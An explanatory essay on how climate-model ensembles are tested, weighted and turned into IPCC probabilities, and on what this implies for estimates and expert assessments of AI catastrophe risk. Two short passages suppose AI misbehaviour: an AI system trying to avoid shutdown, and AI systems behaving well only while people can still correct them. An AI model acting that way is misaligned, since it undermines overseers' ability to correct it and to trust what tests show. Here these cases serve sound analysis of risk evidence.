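Weather forecasters call an ensemble reliable if events it gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. They test this with a rank histogram. Suppose nine models simulate the average temperature in one place. The researcher sorts the nine results from lowest to highest and finds where the observed temperature falls among them. It can be below all nine, above all nine or in one of the eight gaps between them, which makes ten possible positions. If the real climate is statistically indistinguishable from the models, each position has a 10% chance.

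One place reveals very little, so the researcher repeats this for thousands of places and counts how often the observation lands in each position.

| Shape of the histogram | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Flat | The spread is about right |
| High at both ends | The spread is too narrow, and observations often fall outside it |
| High in the middle | The spread is too wide |
| High at one end | The models are mostly too high or mostly too low |

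In 2010, Annan and Hargreaves applied this test to the third-phase models' simulations of surface temperature, rainfall and air pressure at sea level. The histograms were nearly flat, with small but statistically significant departures. They were slightly high in the middle, so the spread was, if anything, too wide. Many climate scientists at the time thought it was too narrow. Annan argued that they thought so because they expected the truth to be at the average of the models and treated its distance from the average as a fault.

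The test uses thousands of places, but errors at neighbouring places are related, so it is weaker than it would be if they were independent. Annan and Hargreaves estimated that the temperature, rainfall and pressure maps each contained the equivalent of only about three to eight independent observations. Suppose a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time contains it only 70% of the time. Five independent observations would still all fall inside that range about one time in six.

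*Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) notes that unreliable ensembles can produce flat histograms and reliable ones can produce histograms that aren't flat. For example, if the models are too warm in the tropics and too cold near the poles, the two regions' histograms slope in opposite directions, and combining them may cancel the slopes.

Tuning models to the present climate also moves them closer to the observations used in the test, so the spread looks wider relative to the errors than it would for a climate nobody has observed. The last ice age provides a fairer test because modellers had relied on it much less. Annan and Hargreaves report that the indistinguishable reading fit the ice-age data fairly well too. Annan acknowledged, however, that none of this shows that the projections for the future are good.

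### Why the spread can be too narrow or too wide

An ensemble's spread does not measure the error from a process that every model leaves out. Suppose ten models project between 2.5°C and 3.5°C of warming, and all omit a release of carbon from soils that would add 1.5°C. The corrected projections would run from 4°C to 5°C, outside the original range, but the spread would still be one degree.

Tuning to the same data can narrow the spread in a similar way. If natural variability caused part of the warming in a short record, and every group tuned its model to match that warming, the models would agree more closely and share an error. Groups also habitually submit only their best version, which narrows the spread further.

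The spread can also be too wide, because an ensemble may contain models that observations already contradict. A model that simulates almost no September sea ice today widens the range of projections for future ice, even though its own projection is implausible. Several models in CMIP's sixth phase warm more than other evidence supports, which raises the top of the range for global temperature. Natural variability also adds to the spread if researchers compare single runs of each model.

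These effects can't be expected to cancel, and we can't tell from the size of the spread which of them dominates. The standard deviation of climate sensitivity was 0.78°C in CMIP's first phase, 0.92°C in the second and 0.69°C in the third, and Knutti and colleagues found that the fall was not statistically significant. Over that decade, the models became much better at reproducing the present climate, but the spread hardly changed. A narrower spread would not by itself have shown that scientists knew more.

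### A trend that none of 598 runs reproduced

The tropical Pacific is warmer in the west than in the east, where cold water rises to the surface. Most climate models project that greenhouse gases will reduce this difference by warming the east faster. But between 1979 and 2023, the west warmed by about 0.6°C more than the east, according to *Perturbing the surface energy balance to emulate the historical pattern of tropical* (2025).

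Natural variability could produce such a trend in some runs of a model but not in others. In *Systematic climate model biases in the large-scale pattern of recent sea-surface temperature* (2022), Wills, Dong and colleagues therefore used initial-condition ensembles from 16 models, with at least ten runs of each and 598 in total. They looked for the combined pattern of sea surface temperature and air pressure in which the observations differed most from the models. None of the 598 runs reproduced the observed 1979–2020 trend in that pattern, and only one came close.

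This result is partly due to the search, which selected a pattern that the models have trouble matching. But simpler measures also showed a large mismatch. The warmest part of the western Pacific and Indian Oceans warmed about 1.3 times as fast as the tropics as a whole. In most models the ratio was close to 1, and only a few runs of a single model reached 1.3. Seager, Henderson and Cane (2022) also found that the observed Pacific trends were at or beyond the far edge of what the models can produce.

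Scientists still disagree about whether the mismatch arose because the real ocean went through an unusual natural swing or because the models respond wrongly to greenhouse gases and other human influences. Wills and colleagues think the models' response explains at least part of the mismatch, because it is also large in regions where natural variability is thought to be small. The problem persists in newer models. In *Remote Influences of Land Surface Temperature and their Implications for Sea Surface* (2026), only a few of ten runs of the CM4X model showed cooling in the southeastern tropical Pacific.

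The nearly flat histograms of 2010 are consistent with this failure, because they tested long-term averages and not trends. An ensemble can have about the right spread for one quantity and far too little for another. The climate scientist R. Saravanan uses the Pacific trend to distinguish precision, which is how closely the models' projections agree, from accuracy, which is how close they are to the truth. On this view, a better set of models might have a wider spread and still deserve more trust.

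### Why the IPCC calls a 90% range "likely"

The IPCC expresses probabilities in fixed terms. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The IPCC separately rates confidence, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Saravanan compares this confidence rating to an error bar on the error bar.

In its 2007 report, the IPCC used expert judgement to set its likely range for warming by 2100, rather than taking the range directly from the models. Rowlands and colleagues, in a paper quoted in the Science of Doom blog post *Natural variability and chaos five* (2014), explain that the experts set the range from 40% below the models' average to 60% above it. An average of 3°C would give a likely range of 1.8–4.8°C. The experts also drew on simpler models and on evidence about the carbon cycle, which can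 add to warming.

The IPCC's 2013 report used a simpler rule. It calculated the range that contained the middle 90% of the models and called it "likely" instead of "very likely", to allow for uncertainty that the models didn't represent. For the highest-emission scenario, the range was 2.6–4.8°C of warming by 2081–2100, relative to 1986–2005. Counting models would put the chance of an outcome outside this range at 10%, but "likely" allows for a chance as high as 34%.

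The IPCC didn't say how much wider a true 90% range would be. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve and "likely" means exactly 66%, it would be about 1.7 times as wide, or roughly 1.8–5.6°C. The IPCC based the adjustment on judgement rather than a formula applied to the models, but readers could see it because the report gave both the models' range and the probability the IPCC attached to that range.

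### Probabilities or possibilities

Some scientists and philosophers think even this goes too far. As Knutti and colleagues report, David Stainforth and others argued in 2007 that nobody can assign meaningful weights to climate models, or even define the space of plausible ones, because every model differs so much from the real climate that its weight is essentially zero. They proposed treating the range of model results as the minimum range of possibilities, with the real range perhaps much wider.

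The philosophers Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav interpret each model's result as something that could really happen. If eight of ten models project more than 3°C of warming, they would conclude that warming above and below 3°C are both possible, but not that the chance of more than 3°C is 80%. Wendy Parker has criticised using ensemble probabilities to advise policymakers. These critics commonly argue that statistical methods require something like a random, independent sample, which no existing ensemble provides.

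Knutti and colleagues accept that Stainforth's point may be strictly true, but reply that climate scientists already choose between models whenever they retire an old one. They think the problem may lie more in how scientists communicate probabilities than in how they calculate them. Any probability depends on the models, observations and statistical assumptions used to produce it, which users need to know.

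The philosopher Corey Dethier gives a fuller defence in a draft paper, *Ensembles as Evidence, Not Experts*, arguing that the spread is evidence of how far to trust the average. One model that gives a climate sensitivity of 2.5°C does not show whether the true value is probably within 0.25°C or within 1°C of that figure. Ten models provide some evidence of this, although their distribution still needs interpretation. Treating the models only as a list of possibilities discards that evidence.

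Dethier also points out that scientists often need probabilities in the middle of a calculation. For example, to work out how much of past warming came from carbon dioxide, they compare observed temperatures with the pattern of change that climate models predict for each possible cause. If they use only the average of the models' patterns, they treat it as exact and carry its errors into the result. In tests on artificial data with known answers, methods that used the whole spread of patterns were more accurate and more reliable.

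The critics' main worry is that ensembles contain too few extreme models. Dethier replies that this is a bigger problem for a list of possibilities. Even if ten models were a random sample, the chance that at least one of them represented an outcome from the most extreme 5% would be only:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A probability distribution fitted to the ten results gives some probability to outcomes above the highest or below the lowest, but that probability may be far too low. Dethier concedes that the probabilities could lead to bad policy if scientists can't predict and correct the error, and regards whether they can as an empirical question.

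The Pacific trend is a problem for both sides, because none of the 598 runs included it and a distribution fitted to them made it very unlikely. Someone who follows Stainforth and treats the range as a minimum would have been less surprised, but would have had no estimate of how likely the trend was. A planner choosing the height of a sea wall needs more than a minimum range, which gives no basis for stopping at one height rather than building higher. The IPCC compromises by calculating a range from the models and then lowering the probability attached to it.

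### A spread of probabilities instead of outcomes

A climate model produces an outcome, such as 3°C of warming, and researchers can turn a set of outcomes into probabilities by counting. An estimate of AI catastrophe is already a probability, and the event itself will either happen or not. The truth therefore can't be one more draw from the population of estimates, and no rank histogram can test the spread of estimates for a single event. (Forecasts of numbers, such as benchmark scores, are different. Researchers could rank each result among the forecasts, and the recent record suggests that many results would be near the top.)

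The spread between models also affects decisions, because it can raise the expected damage even when the average warming is the same. Suppose climate damage rises with the square of warming, and three equally credible models project 2°C, 3°C and 4°C. The average damage is (4 + 9 + 16)/3, or about 9.7 units, compared with 9 units if all three models project 3°C.

For a single bet at fixed stakes, a spread of probabilities has no such effect. Suppose a safety measure costs $5 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. In one case, every estimator puts the chance of the catastrophe at 10%. In another, half say 1% and half say 19%, and both halves are equally credible. The expected loss without the measure is:

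all say 10%: 0.10 × $100 billion = $10 billion

half say 1%, half say 19%: 0.5 × 0.01 × $100 billion + 0.5 × 0.19 × $100 billion = $10 billion

Someone who minimises expected loss should pay for the measure in both cases. Expected loss is proportional to the probability, so only the average probability matters.

This changes if the decision can wait. Suppose a study could show which half is right before anyone has to pay. If the risk is 1%, the expected loss is $1 billion, so it is better not to buy the measure. If the risk is 19%, it is better to buy it for $5 billion. The expected cost with the study is (1 + 5)/2, or $3 billion, compared with $5 billion without it. The study is therefore worth doing if it costs less than $2 billion, counting the extra risk people run while they wait for the result. Waiting is especially valuable when one of the options is irreversible. A company can publish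 an AI model next year instead of today, but it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

But investigating a wide spread is valuable only if the evidence could change the decision. Suppose the study shifts the balance between the two halves from 50:50 to 60:40 either way. The average estimate would become 11.8% or 8.2%. Both are above 5%, the point at which the measure is worth buying, so the decision would stay the same and the study would have no value. The 2023 project with concerned and sceptical forecasters suggests that this could well happen, since its best question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Research can also be valuable when people agree. Ten people may all say 10% because they all expect the same test of AI systems to move them to 1% or 19%, in which case the test is as valuable as the study that settles the dispute.

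The spread also matters when people face the same unknown risk repeatedly. If the chance of a major AI disaster is 10% every year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 65%. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 19% every year, the average is still 10%, but the chance over ten years is:

1 − (0.99¹⁰ + 0.81¹⁰)/2 ≈ 49%

Averaging the annual estimates before calculating the risk over a decade overestimates that risk. If the stakes also vary, so that the people who give 19% expect a worse catastrophe than the people who give 1%, multiplying the average probability by the average loss underestimates the expected loss.

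### How a wide spread can still miss

Estimates of AI catastrophe can differ by a large factor and still all be too low. In the 2022 tournament, the groups' median probabilities of AI causing extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.38% to 4.75%, a twelvefold difference that covers less than five percentage points. These medians would all be too low if the best possible use of today's evidence supported 10%, and all too high if it supported 0.01%. The full range of published figures, from below 0.01% to 99%, almost certainly includes the probability that the evidence supports, but it is too wide to guide any decision.

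As with climate models, an omission that all the estimates share doesn't show up in their spread. Suppose ten risk models cover only AI systems that seek power, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 0.1% to 20%, with a median of 2%. If all ten leave out an unrelated danger that has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the median should be about 12%. The width of the range reflects how much the estimates of the risk from power-seeking differ, and it would be the same if the other danger didn't exist.

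The IPCC allowed for omissions by lowering the probability attached to its range. This makes very high and very low warming more likely, so it can change a decision. Someone who replaces "5%, with a range of 2–10%" with "5%, with a range of 1–20%" has admitted more uncertainty, but has changed nothing for a single bet at fixed stakes. To affect that bet, doubt about a risk model has to change the probability itself. Suppose a model gives 0.1%, and there is a 10% chance that it leaves out something important, in which case the risk is 10%:

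0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

The estimate is now 11 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. The same amount of doubt has much less effect on a high estimate. If a model gives 20%, and there is a 10% chance that it overlooks safeguards that would reduce the risk to 2%, the corrected figure is 18.2%. In both cases the size of the doubt is a judgement, as it was for the IPCC, and a very low estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on that judgement.

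## How outside evidence overruled the models that warm too much

Climate sensitivity ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C across the models in CMIP's sixth phase, a wider range than the fifth phase's 2.1°C to 4.7°C. ClimateForesight's *The “hot model” problem* counts 10 models out of 55 above 5°C. Weighting the models equally would imply an 18% chance that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by more than 5°C.

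For global temperature, the IPCC's 2021 report relied heavily on evidence from outside this ensemble, and projected less warming than the models did on average. In 2013, the IPCC had taken the range of the middle 90% of the models and lowered the probability it attached to that range.

### Three kinds of evidence about one number

Much of that evidence came from *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), a review by 25 scientists. They began by defining climate sensitivity, because they thought vague or differing definitions had made some earlier estimates seem to conflict. They imagined a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, extrapolated from the first 150 years to the point where the planet again loses as much heat as it gains, and halved the resulting warming to get the figure for one doubling.

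They then looked at three kinds of evidence. Satellite observations, theory and detailed simulations of clouds show how individual processes, such as changes in cloud cover, strengthen or weaken warming. The historical record shows how much the world has warmed since the nineteenth century. Chemical and geological traces show how cold the last ice age was and how warm some earlier periods were.

All three are informative about the same quantity, λ, the extra heat that escapes to space for each degree of warming. Climate sensitivity, S, follows from it:

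S = F / λ

F is the extra heat that doubled carbon dioxide traps, about 4 watts per square metre. (Sherwood and colleagues write λ as a negative number.) The ice age shows how the past can constrain S. Suppose, in round numbers for illustration, that ice sheets, dust and lower carbon dioxide reduced the planet's heat supply by 8 watts per square metre, and the world was 5°C colder. Then λ is 8/5 = 1.6, and S, which is F/λ, is 4/1.6 = 2.5°C. If S were 5°C, λ would be 0.8 and the cooling would have been 10°C.

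To combine the evidence, Sherwood and colleagues multiplied:

P(S | all evidence) ∝ P(S | processes) × P(historical record | S) × P(past climates | S)

Multiplying gives a different result from averaging the three answers. If one kind of evidence shows that S is above 3°C and another shows that it is between 0°C and 4°C, together they show that it is between 3°C and 4°C. Averaging the two would still give some probability to 1°C, which the first kind of evidence rules out.

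A simplified calculation with two bell curves shows how much this helps. The evidence from processes gives a λ of 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.44, and the historical record gives 1.07 with a standard deviation of 0.55. Their product is a narrower bell curve, whose centre is the average of the two values weighted by one over the variance:

λ = (1.30/0.44² + 1.07/0.55²) / (1/0.44² + 1/0.55²) ≈ 1.21

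standard deviation = 1 / √(1/0.44² + 1/0.55²) ≈ 0.34

This corresponds to an S of about 3.3°C, but the 90% range that Sherwood and colleagues report for this shortcut is still 2.2–6.9°C. The range extends much further above 3.3°C than below it because S is F divided by λ, so when λ is small, a slight decrease in it raises S a lot. The evidence from past climates removes most of that upper tail, and the full calculation gives a central estimate of 3.1°C. The table shows how leaving out some of the evidence or starting from a different prior changes the result.

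| Evidence used | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Without processes | 2.4–4.1°C | 2.0–5.2°C |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7°C | 2.0–4.6°C |
| Without past climates | 2.6–4.6°C | 2.2–6.4°C |
| All three, with every S equally likely beforehand | 2.8–4.5°C | 2.4–5.7°C |

The multiplication is valid only if an error in one kind of evidence doesn't also affect another. Sherwood and colleagues therefore looked for shared sources of error and found one important candidate, the geographical pattern of ocean warming, which influences clouds and so affects the evidence from both processes and the historical record. When they allowed for this in the shortcut calculation, the 90% range widened only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C.

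Sherwood and colleagues chose not to use the spread of sensitivities in climate models as evidence. They did use climate models to interpret observations, for example to work out how the pattern of ocean warming had affected the historical record. This showed that the record was compatible with higher sensitivities than simpler calculations had given. So the evidence depended partly on the models, but not on how many of them had a high sensitivity.

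Nearly all the progress was at the low end of the 1.5–4.5°C range that the IPCC had called likely in 2013. A sensitivity above 4.5°C remained possible, but only if several things were true at once. Clouds would have to amplify warming more than satellites and detailed simulations suggest. Aerosols would need to have hidden much of the past warming, or recent ocean patterns to have held it back unusually strongly. The ice age evidence would also have to be misleading, for instance because dust and ice sheets had cooled the planet much less than scientists think.

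### How the IPCC built its projections

The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report* (2021) drew on similar kinds of evidence. Its best estimate of climate sensitivity was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C. It combined two sources to turn this estimate into projections for each emissions scenario.

One source was a set of three studies that had used observed warming to adjust the CMIP6 projections. The IPCC took the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles from each study and averaged them percentile by percentile. The other was an emulator, a very simple climate model that researchers can set to any sensitivity they want. This one had two layers, roughly the surface and the deep ocean. The IPCC chose its settings from climate sensitivity and the transient climate response, which measures warming while carbon dioxide is still rising:

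heat escaping to space per degree = F / sensitivity = 4.0 / 3.0 ≈ 1.33

heat entering the deep ocean per degree = F / transient response − F / sensitivity = 4.0 / 1.8 − 4.0 / 3.0 ≈ 0.89

A low setting used a sensitivity of 2°C and a transient response of 1.2°C, and a high one used 5°C and 2.4°C. Finally, the IPCC averaged the emulator's percentiles with those from the three studies, giving each source half the weight and leaving out the raw average of the models.

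Averaging percentiles is more cautious than multiplying likelihoods. If both sources had had the same central value and a range 2°C wide, averaging would have kept that width, while multiplying two bell curves would have narrowed it to 1.4°C. Multiplying would have been hard to justify here, because the warming of recent decades had influenced both sources.

For very high emissions, the IPCC estimated 3.5°C of warming by 2081–2100 relative to 1995–2014, with a very likely range of 2.4–4.8°C. The plain average of the 33 models that Brunner and colleagues studied was 4.1°C for the same period. The IPCC's range was close to the one in its 2013 report, but the IPCC now called it "very likely" instead of "likely" because several methods had given consistent results.

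For most other quantities, the IPCC still weighted models equally, as it had in 2013, explaining that no universal, robust weighting method was available. It also didn't weight models for independence. Giving less weight to fifth-phase models with shared components had changed projected global warming by much less than 0.1°C, and nobody had yet done the same analysis for sixth-phase models.

### Advice on using the "hot" models

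The new projections covered global temperature and sea level, but somebody planning a reservoir needs projections of local rainfall. For those, researchers still had to use the CMIP6 models, and many simply averaged them. In May 2022, Hausfather and colleagues warned in *Nature* that this was leading studies to exaggerate future warming. They explained their argument in Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022). The models' average warming in 2100 was between 0.2°C and 0.7°C higher than the IPCC's projections, depending on the scenario.

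They proposed that researchers who need projections for particular dates use only models whose transient response is in the IPCC's likely range, 1.4–2.2°C. This removes about 40% of the models, including some that warm too little. The average of the remaining models closely matches the IPCC's global warming projections, and these models also provide maps of rainfall and extremes. Selecting by climate sensitivity instead works about as well but removes 60% of the models.

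Their other proposal keeps every model. A researcher asks what the world will be like at 2°C of warming, rather than in 2080. If one model reaches 2°C in 2040 and another in 2060, the researcher compares the first model's 2040 with the second model's 2060. The researcher can then use a hot model's information about rainfall without its rapid warming affecting the result. To find out when to expect these conditions, a planner uses the IPCC's separate projection of when the world will reach 2°C.

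This works less well for anything that depends on how fast the world warms. The mix of aerosols in the air can also differ between two simulations at the same temperature. Hausfather and colleagues had written that the world largely looks the same at 2°C however it gets there. The geographer Mike Hulme replied in *‘Climate alone won’t define future worlds’* that economics, politics and technology could produce radically different worlds at that temperature. His objection matters for estimates of harm, since a flood does more damage in a poor country than in a rich one, but it doesn't affect the comparison of rainfall.

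### What selection can discard

A model with an unrealistic global sensitivity can still simulate a particular region well. Hausfather and colleagues concede this and give the example of drought in southwestern North America. Projections of that drought differ widely between models, but the differences have little to do with the models' sensitivity. Removing the hot models would therefore discard information about drought for a reason mostly irrelevant to it.

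Discarding the hot models could also hide a danger. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*, opposed leaving them out of studies of climate damage. Williams and Grant (2024), in *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement?*, give a fuller argument, without claiming that the high sensitivities are correct. Many models leave out processes that could add to warming, such as methane released from tropical wetlands and thawing permafrost. A hot model might be wrong about clouds and still give a useful picture of a world in which those releases are large.

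They also question how much scientists can learn from the distant past. Most past climate changes were slow enough for ice sheets and oceans to adjust, whereas greenhouse gases are now rising within centuries. Williams works on the family of models that produced some of the highest sensitivities in CMIP6, an interest disclosed in the paper.

Hausfather and colleagues also want researchers to study the hot models when assessing unlikely but severe outcomes, so the disagreement over extreme warming is smaller than it looks. Researchers still have to settle how much probability to give those outcomes. Suppose the damage is 10 units if climate sensitivity is about 3°C and 200 if it is above 5°C.

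| Treatment of the hot models | Probability of more than 5°C | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 0% | 10 units |
| Use outside evidence | 5% | 19.5 units |
| Count every model equally | 18% | 44.2 units |

In this example, discarding the hot models nearly halves the expected damage, and counting them equally more than doubles it. A researcher who uses only models within the likely range also excludes about a third of the outcomes that the IPCC considers possible, so those models are suitable for a central estimate but not for a worst case.

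Williams and Grant also worry about confirmation bias. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman's account of how experimenters only gradually approached the correct value of a physical constant. They looked for a mistake when a result came out too high, and checked less carefully when it agreed with earlier results. Some climate modelling groups now choose a sensitivity first and tune their model to match it. If many do this, the models in CMIP's seventh phase may agree better with the IPCC's range, but that agreement won't be evidence that the range is right.

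### A higher estimate in 2026

New work can still shift the balance towards more warming. In August 2026, in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, Jiang, Shi and Raftery estimated how much the world warms for each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emit. They fitted a straight line to the warming and cumulative emissions in each of 37 CMIP6 models. They then combined the models' estimates, giving more weight to models whose lines better matched observed temperatures from 2016 to 2024.

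Weighting the models gave an estimate of 0.58°C of warming per trillion tonnes of CO2, compared with the IPCC's 0.45°C. If recent trends in emissions continue, the weighted estimate implies 2.67°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.39°C using the IPCC's figure. Some models with high sensitivity kept moderate weights, while seven of the 37 models had weights close to zero.

The paper gives 90% ranges of 0.37–0.79°C for its own estimate and 0.27–0.63°C for the IPCC's. But it also gives the IPCC's estimate a standard deviation of 0.18°C, so 0.27–0.63°C spans only one standard deviation either side of the mean, or about 68% of a bell curve. The 90% range would be about 0.15–0.75°C. So the new estimate is higher and more precise than the IPCC's, but the two overlap more than the paper's ranges suggest.

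There are two reasons not to replace the IPCC's figure with this one yet. First, the weights depend on nine years of data, and a model whose typical error is 20% larger than another's gets about a fifth of the other's weight (1.2⁹ ≈ 5.2). Natural variability could easily cause a difference of that size. Second, the straight line relates all the warming to carbon dioxide alone, while the simulations also include methane, aerosols and other influences, and this may account for part of the higher estimate. The method did well when Jiang and colleagues tested it by reconstructing temperatures from 1961 to 2014, but modellers already knew those temperatures when they developed the models.

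### Is there a comparable quantity for AI?

The IPCC could correct the models because scientists had agreed on a quantity to estimate, had evidence about it that didn't come from counting models, and had a body whose assessment governments and researchers would take seriously. People estimating the risk of AI catastrophe mostly lack all three.

Climate sensitivity was a useful quantity to agree on because so much else depends on it. Sherwood and colleagues report that, across models, its correlation with warming in this century under high emissions is 0.95. No single quantity is as informative about AI catastrophe. In Carlsmith's chain of premises, for example, the two least certain each have a probability of 40%. Proving either one true would raise his estimate only from 5% to 13%, and people would still disagree about the other premises.

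An assessment could focus on one such premise, or on a narrower quantity that a trial can measure, such as how much AI helps a novice with one step of a cyberattack. The result would improve risk models that include that step, but people who disagree about whether AI systems will seek power could accept it without changing their estimates of extinction risk.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the estimators

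Some evidence about AI risk already comes from outside the risk models, including trials, tests of AI systems and reports of incidents. It is hard to work out what this evidence implies, because multiplying likelihoods requires knowing how probable an observation would be if the risk were high and if it were low. For the ice age, climate scientists can use physics to estimate these probabilities, since a higher climate sensitivity implies a colder ice age.

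Suppose testers find an AI system that tries to avoid being shut down, and we want to know whether this favours a 10% risk of catastrophe over a 0.1% risk. One person might think testers had a 60% chance of finding this if the risk is 10% and a 20% chance if it is 0.1%, so the finding favours the higher risk by three to one. Another might think the finding equally likely in either case and learn nothing from it. No accepted theory shows which of them has interpreted it correctly.

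Analysts would also need to check whether findings are independent, because several findings from similar tests of closely related AI systems might provide little more evidence than one. Sherwood and colleagues' method of looking for shared errors would work here too. One such error would arise if AI systems behaved well only while people could still correct them, which would make both laboratory tests and incident reports too reassuring.

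### Who could assess the evidence

Proposals for an AI counterpart to the IPCC focus on the body that would do the assessing. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI research had plenty of evidence-gathering and some summaries, but no established process for reaching a consensus on what the evidence shows. He considers the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, written by 96 experts and backed by 30 countries, the best summary available, but doesn't think its writers should also have to produce a consensus. He thinks international AI summits are too political for the task.

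Bommasani's candidate is NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He suggests starting with pilot projects modelled on the IPCC. At the IPCC, governments and organisations nominate experts, who work towards agreement by discussion, without voting. Where the experts can't agree, they describe the uncertainty using a fixed vocabulary and record other interpretations. Outside reviewers examine several drafts.

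NeurIPS could attract the necessary experts, but many of them work for companies with a financial interest in the outcome. Bommasani acknowledges that industry helps lead and fund the conference, and thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. That may be harder than managing conflicts in peer review, because a finding that AI is very dangerous could affect a whole industry at once. A United Nations panel would depend less on companies but be more exposed to government influence. The UN set up a scientific panel on AI, partly inspired by the IPCC, after Bommasani had written most of the paper. He added a note that the panel's function was still unclear and that American opposition might threaten its role.

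His proposal also covers AI policy in general, such as which safeguards have good evidence behind them, and an expert panel could make progress on that without estimating the probability of catastrophe. To do for that probability what the IPCC did for warming, the panel would need evidence strong enough to justify overruling some of its members' estimates. Without that evidence, it could only poll its members and produce another judgement-based estimate, though probably a more influential one.

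## How weights and averaging rules change AI forecasts

An expert panel that can only poll its members has to decide how much weight to give each answer and how to average the answers. Epoch AI made both choices in its review of forecasts of when AI will transform the world (Wynroe et al., 2023). The review lists each staff member's weights, so anyone can redo the calculation and see how much the result depends on the weights.

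### Five models and eight sets of weights

The review covered forecasts of "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its forecasts are now out of date. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that a later model, which also starts from comparisons with the brain, originally gave a date of 2040. Updated for faster progress in computing and algorithms, that model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The review is still useful for showing how weights change a forecast.

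The first of its five explicit models was biological anchors. The second was based on simulating a whole human brain, and the third on the discoveries that researchers still need to make. The fourth, "semi-informative priors", treats the history of AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimates the chance that the next one succeeds. The fifth is based on how often the world economy has moved to a much more productive way of working.

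Eight staff members judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. The team scaled each person's weights to add up to one, then averaged them.

| Model | Probability by 2050 | Equal weights | Team average | Respondent 1 | Respondent 2 | Respondent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
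| Economic transitions | 8% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Brain simulation | 25% | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Discoveries | 8% | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| **Weighted average** | | **20%** | **27%** | **38%** | **26%** | **16%** |

Respondent 1's rounded weights add up to 1.01, so the last row rescales them. The team got 27% from smooth curves it fitted to each model, while the rounded numbers in the table give 29%. Respondent 3, who gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, has the highest result of any staff member, at 41%.

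Every column uses the same five models and the same evidence about AI. The result varies from 16% to 41% almost entirely because staff members trusted biological anchors to different degrees. Moving a tenth of the total weight from semi-informative priors to biological anchors raises the result by 3.6 percentage points.

These weights were the opinions of Epoch AI's staff. ClimWIP bases its weights on measured distances from observations, but the staff had nothing comparable because they were weighting models of an event that had never happened. The review warned readers not to take the numbers too literally.

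Scaling the weights to add up to one also hides any doubt about whether one of the models is right. Someone who gives each of five models a 12% chance of being right ends up with weights of 0.20, the same as someone who gives each a 20% chance and is therefore certain that one of them is right. But the first person thinks there is a 40% chance that none of the models is right. Their overall probability of transformative AI by 2050 could be anywhere from 12% to 52%, depending on how likely they think it is in that case.

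The review also averaged five judgement-based forecasts, from a survey of AI researchers, the platform Metaculus, a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety and two individuals. These gave probabilities between 40% and 63% for 2050, and their weighted average was 57%. The weights hardly mattered here because the forecasts were similar. Using each staff member's own weights gives averages between 54% and 59%.

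Epoch AI kept the two averages separate. They differ by 30 points (27% and 57%), which is more than the difference between the results of any two staff members' weightings of the models. Choosing whether to trust models or people therefore affected the forecast more than choosing how to weight the models. Combining all ten forecasts would have counted some evidence twice, because one of the individuals, Ajeya Cotra, had built the biological anchors model and based her personal forecast on an updated version of it.

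### Averaging probabilities or odds

The review used different averaging rules for its two groups of forecasts. For the models it used linear pooling, which takes the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N

For the judgement-based forecasts it used geometric pooling of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule multiplies the odds together, each raised to the power of its weight, and converts the result back into a probability:

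pooled odds = odds₁^w₁ × odds₂^w₂ × … × odds_N^w_N

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

For forecasts close to 50% the two rules give almost the same answer. Linear pooling of the five judgement-based forecasts would also have given 57%. The rules diverge when somebody gives a very low or very high probability, as people often do for AI catastrophe. At the end of the 2023 project that brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics, the two groups' medians were 20% and 0.12%. With equal weights, geometric pooling gives:

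pooled odds = √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, a probability of about 1.7%

Linear pooling gives about 10%, six times as much. The table shows how the two results respond when one side changes its estimate.

| Concerned group | Sceptics | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

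Under linear pooling, a tenfold change in the sceptics' estimate moves the result by only 0.05 percentage points. The same change has a large effect under geometric pooling, where a single estimate of zero makes the whole result zero.

Choosing a rule can therefore have the same effect as choosing weights. Linear pooling would give 1.7% only if the concerned group received just 8% of the weight. Someone who pools the odds and reports that both groups counted equally has described the formula correctly, but a reader who thinks in probabilities will probably misunderstand the claim.

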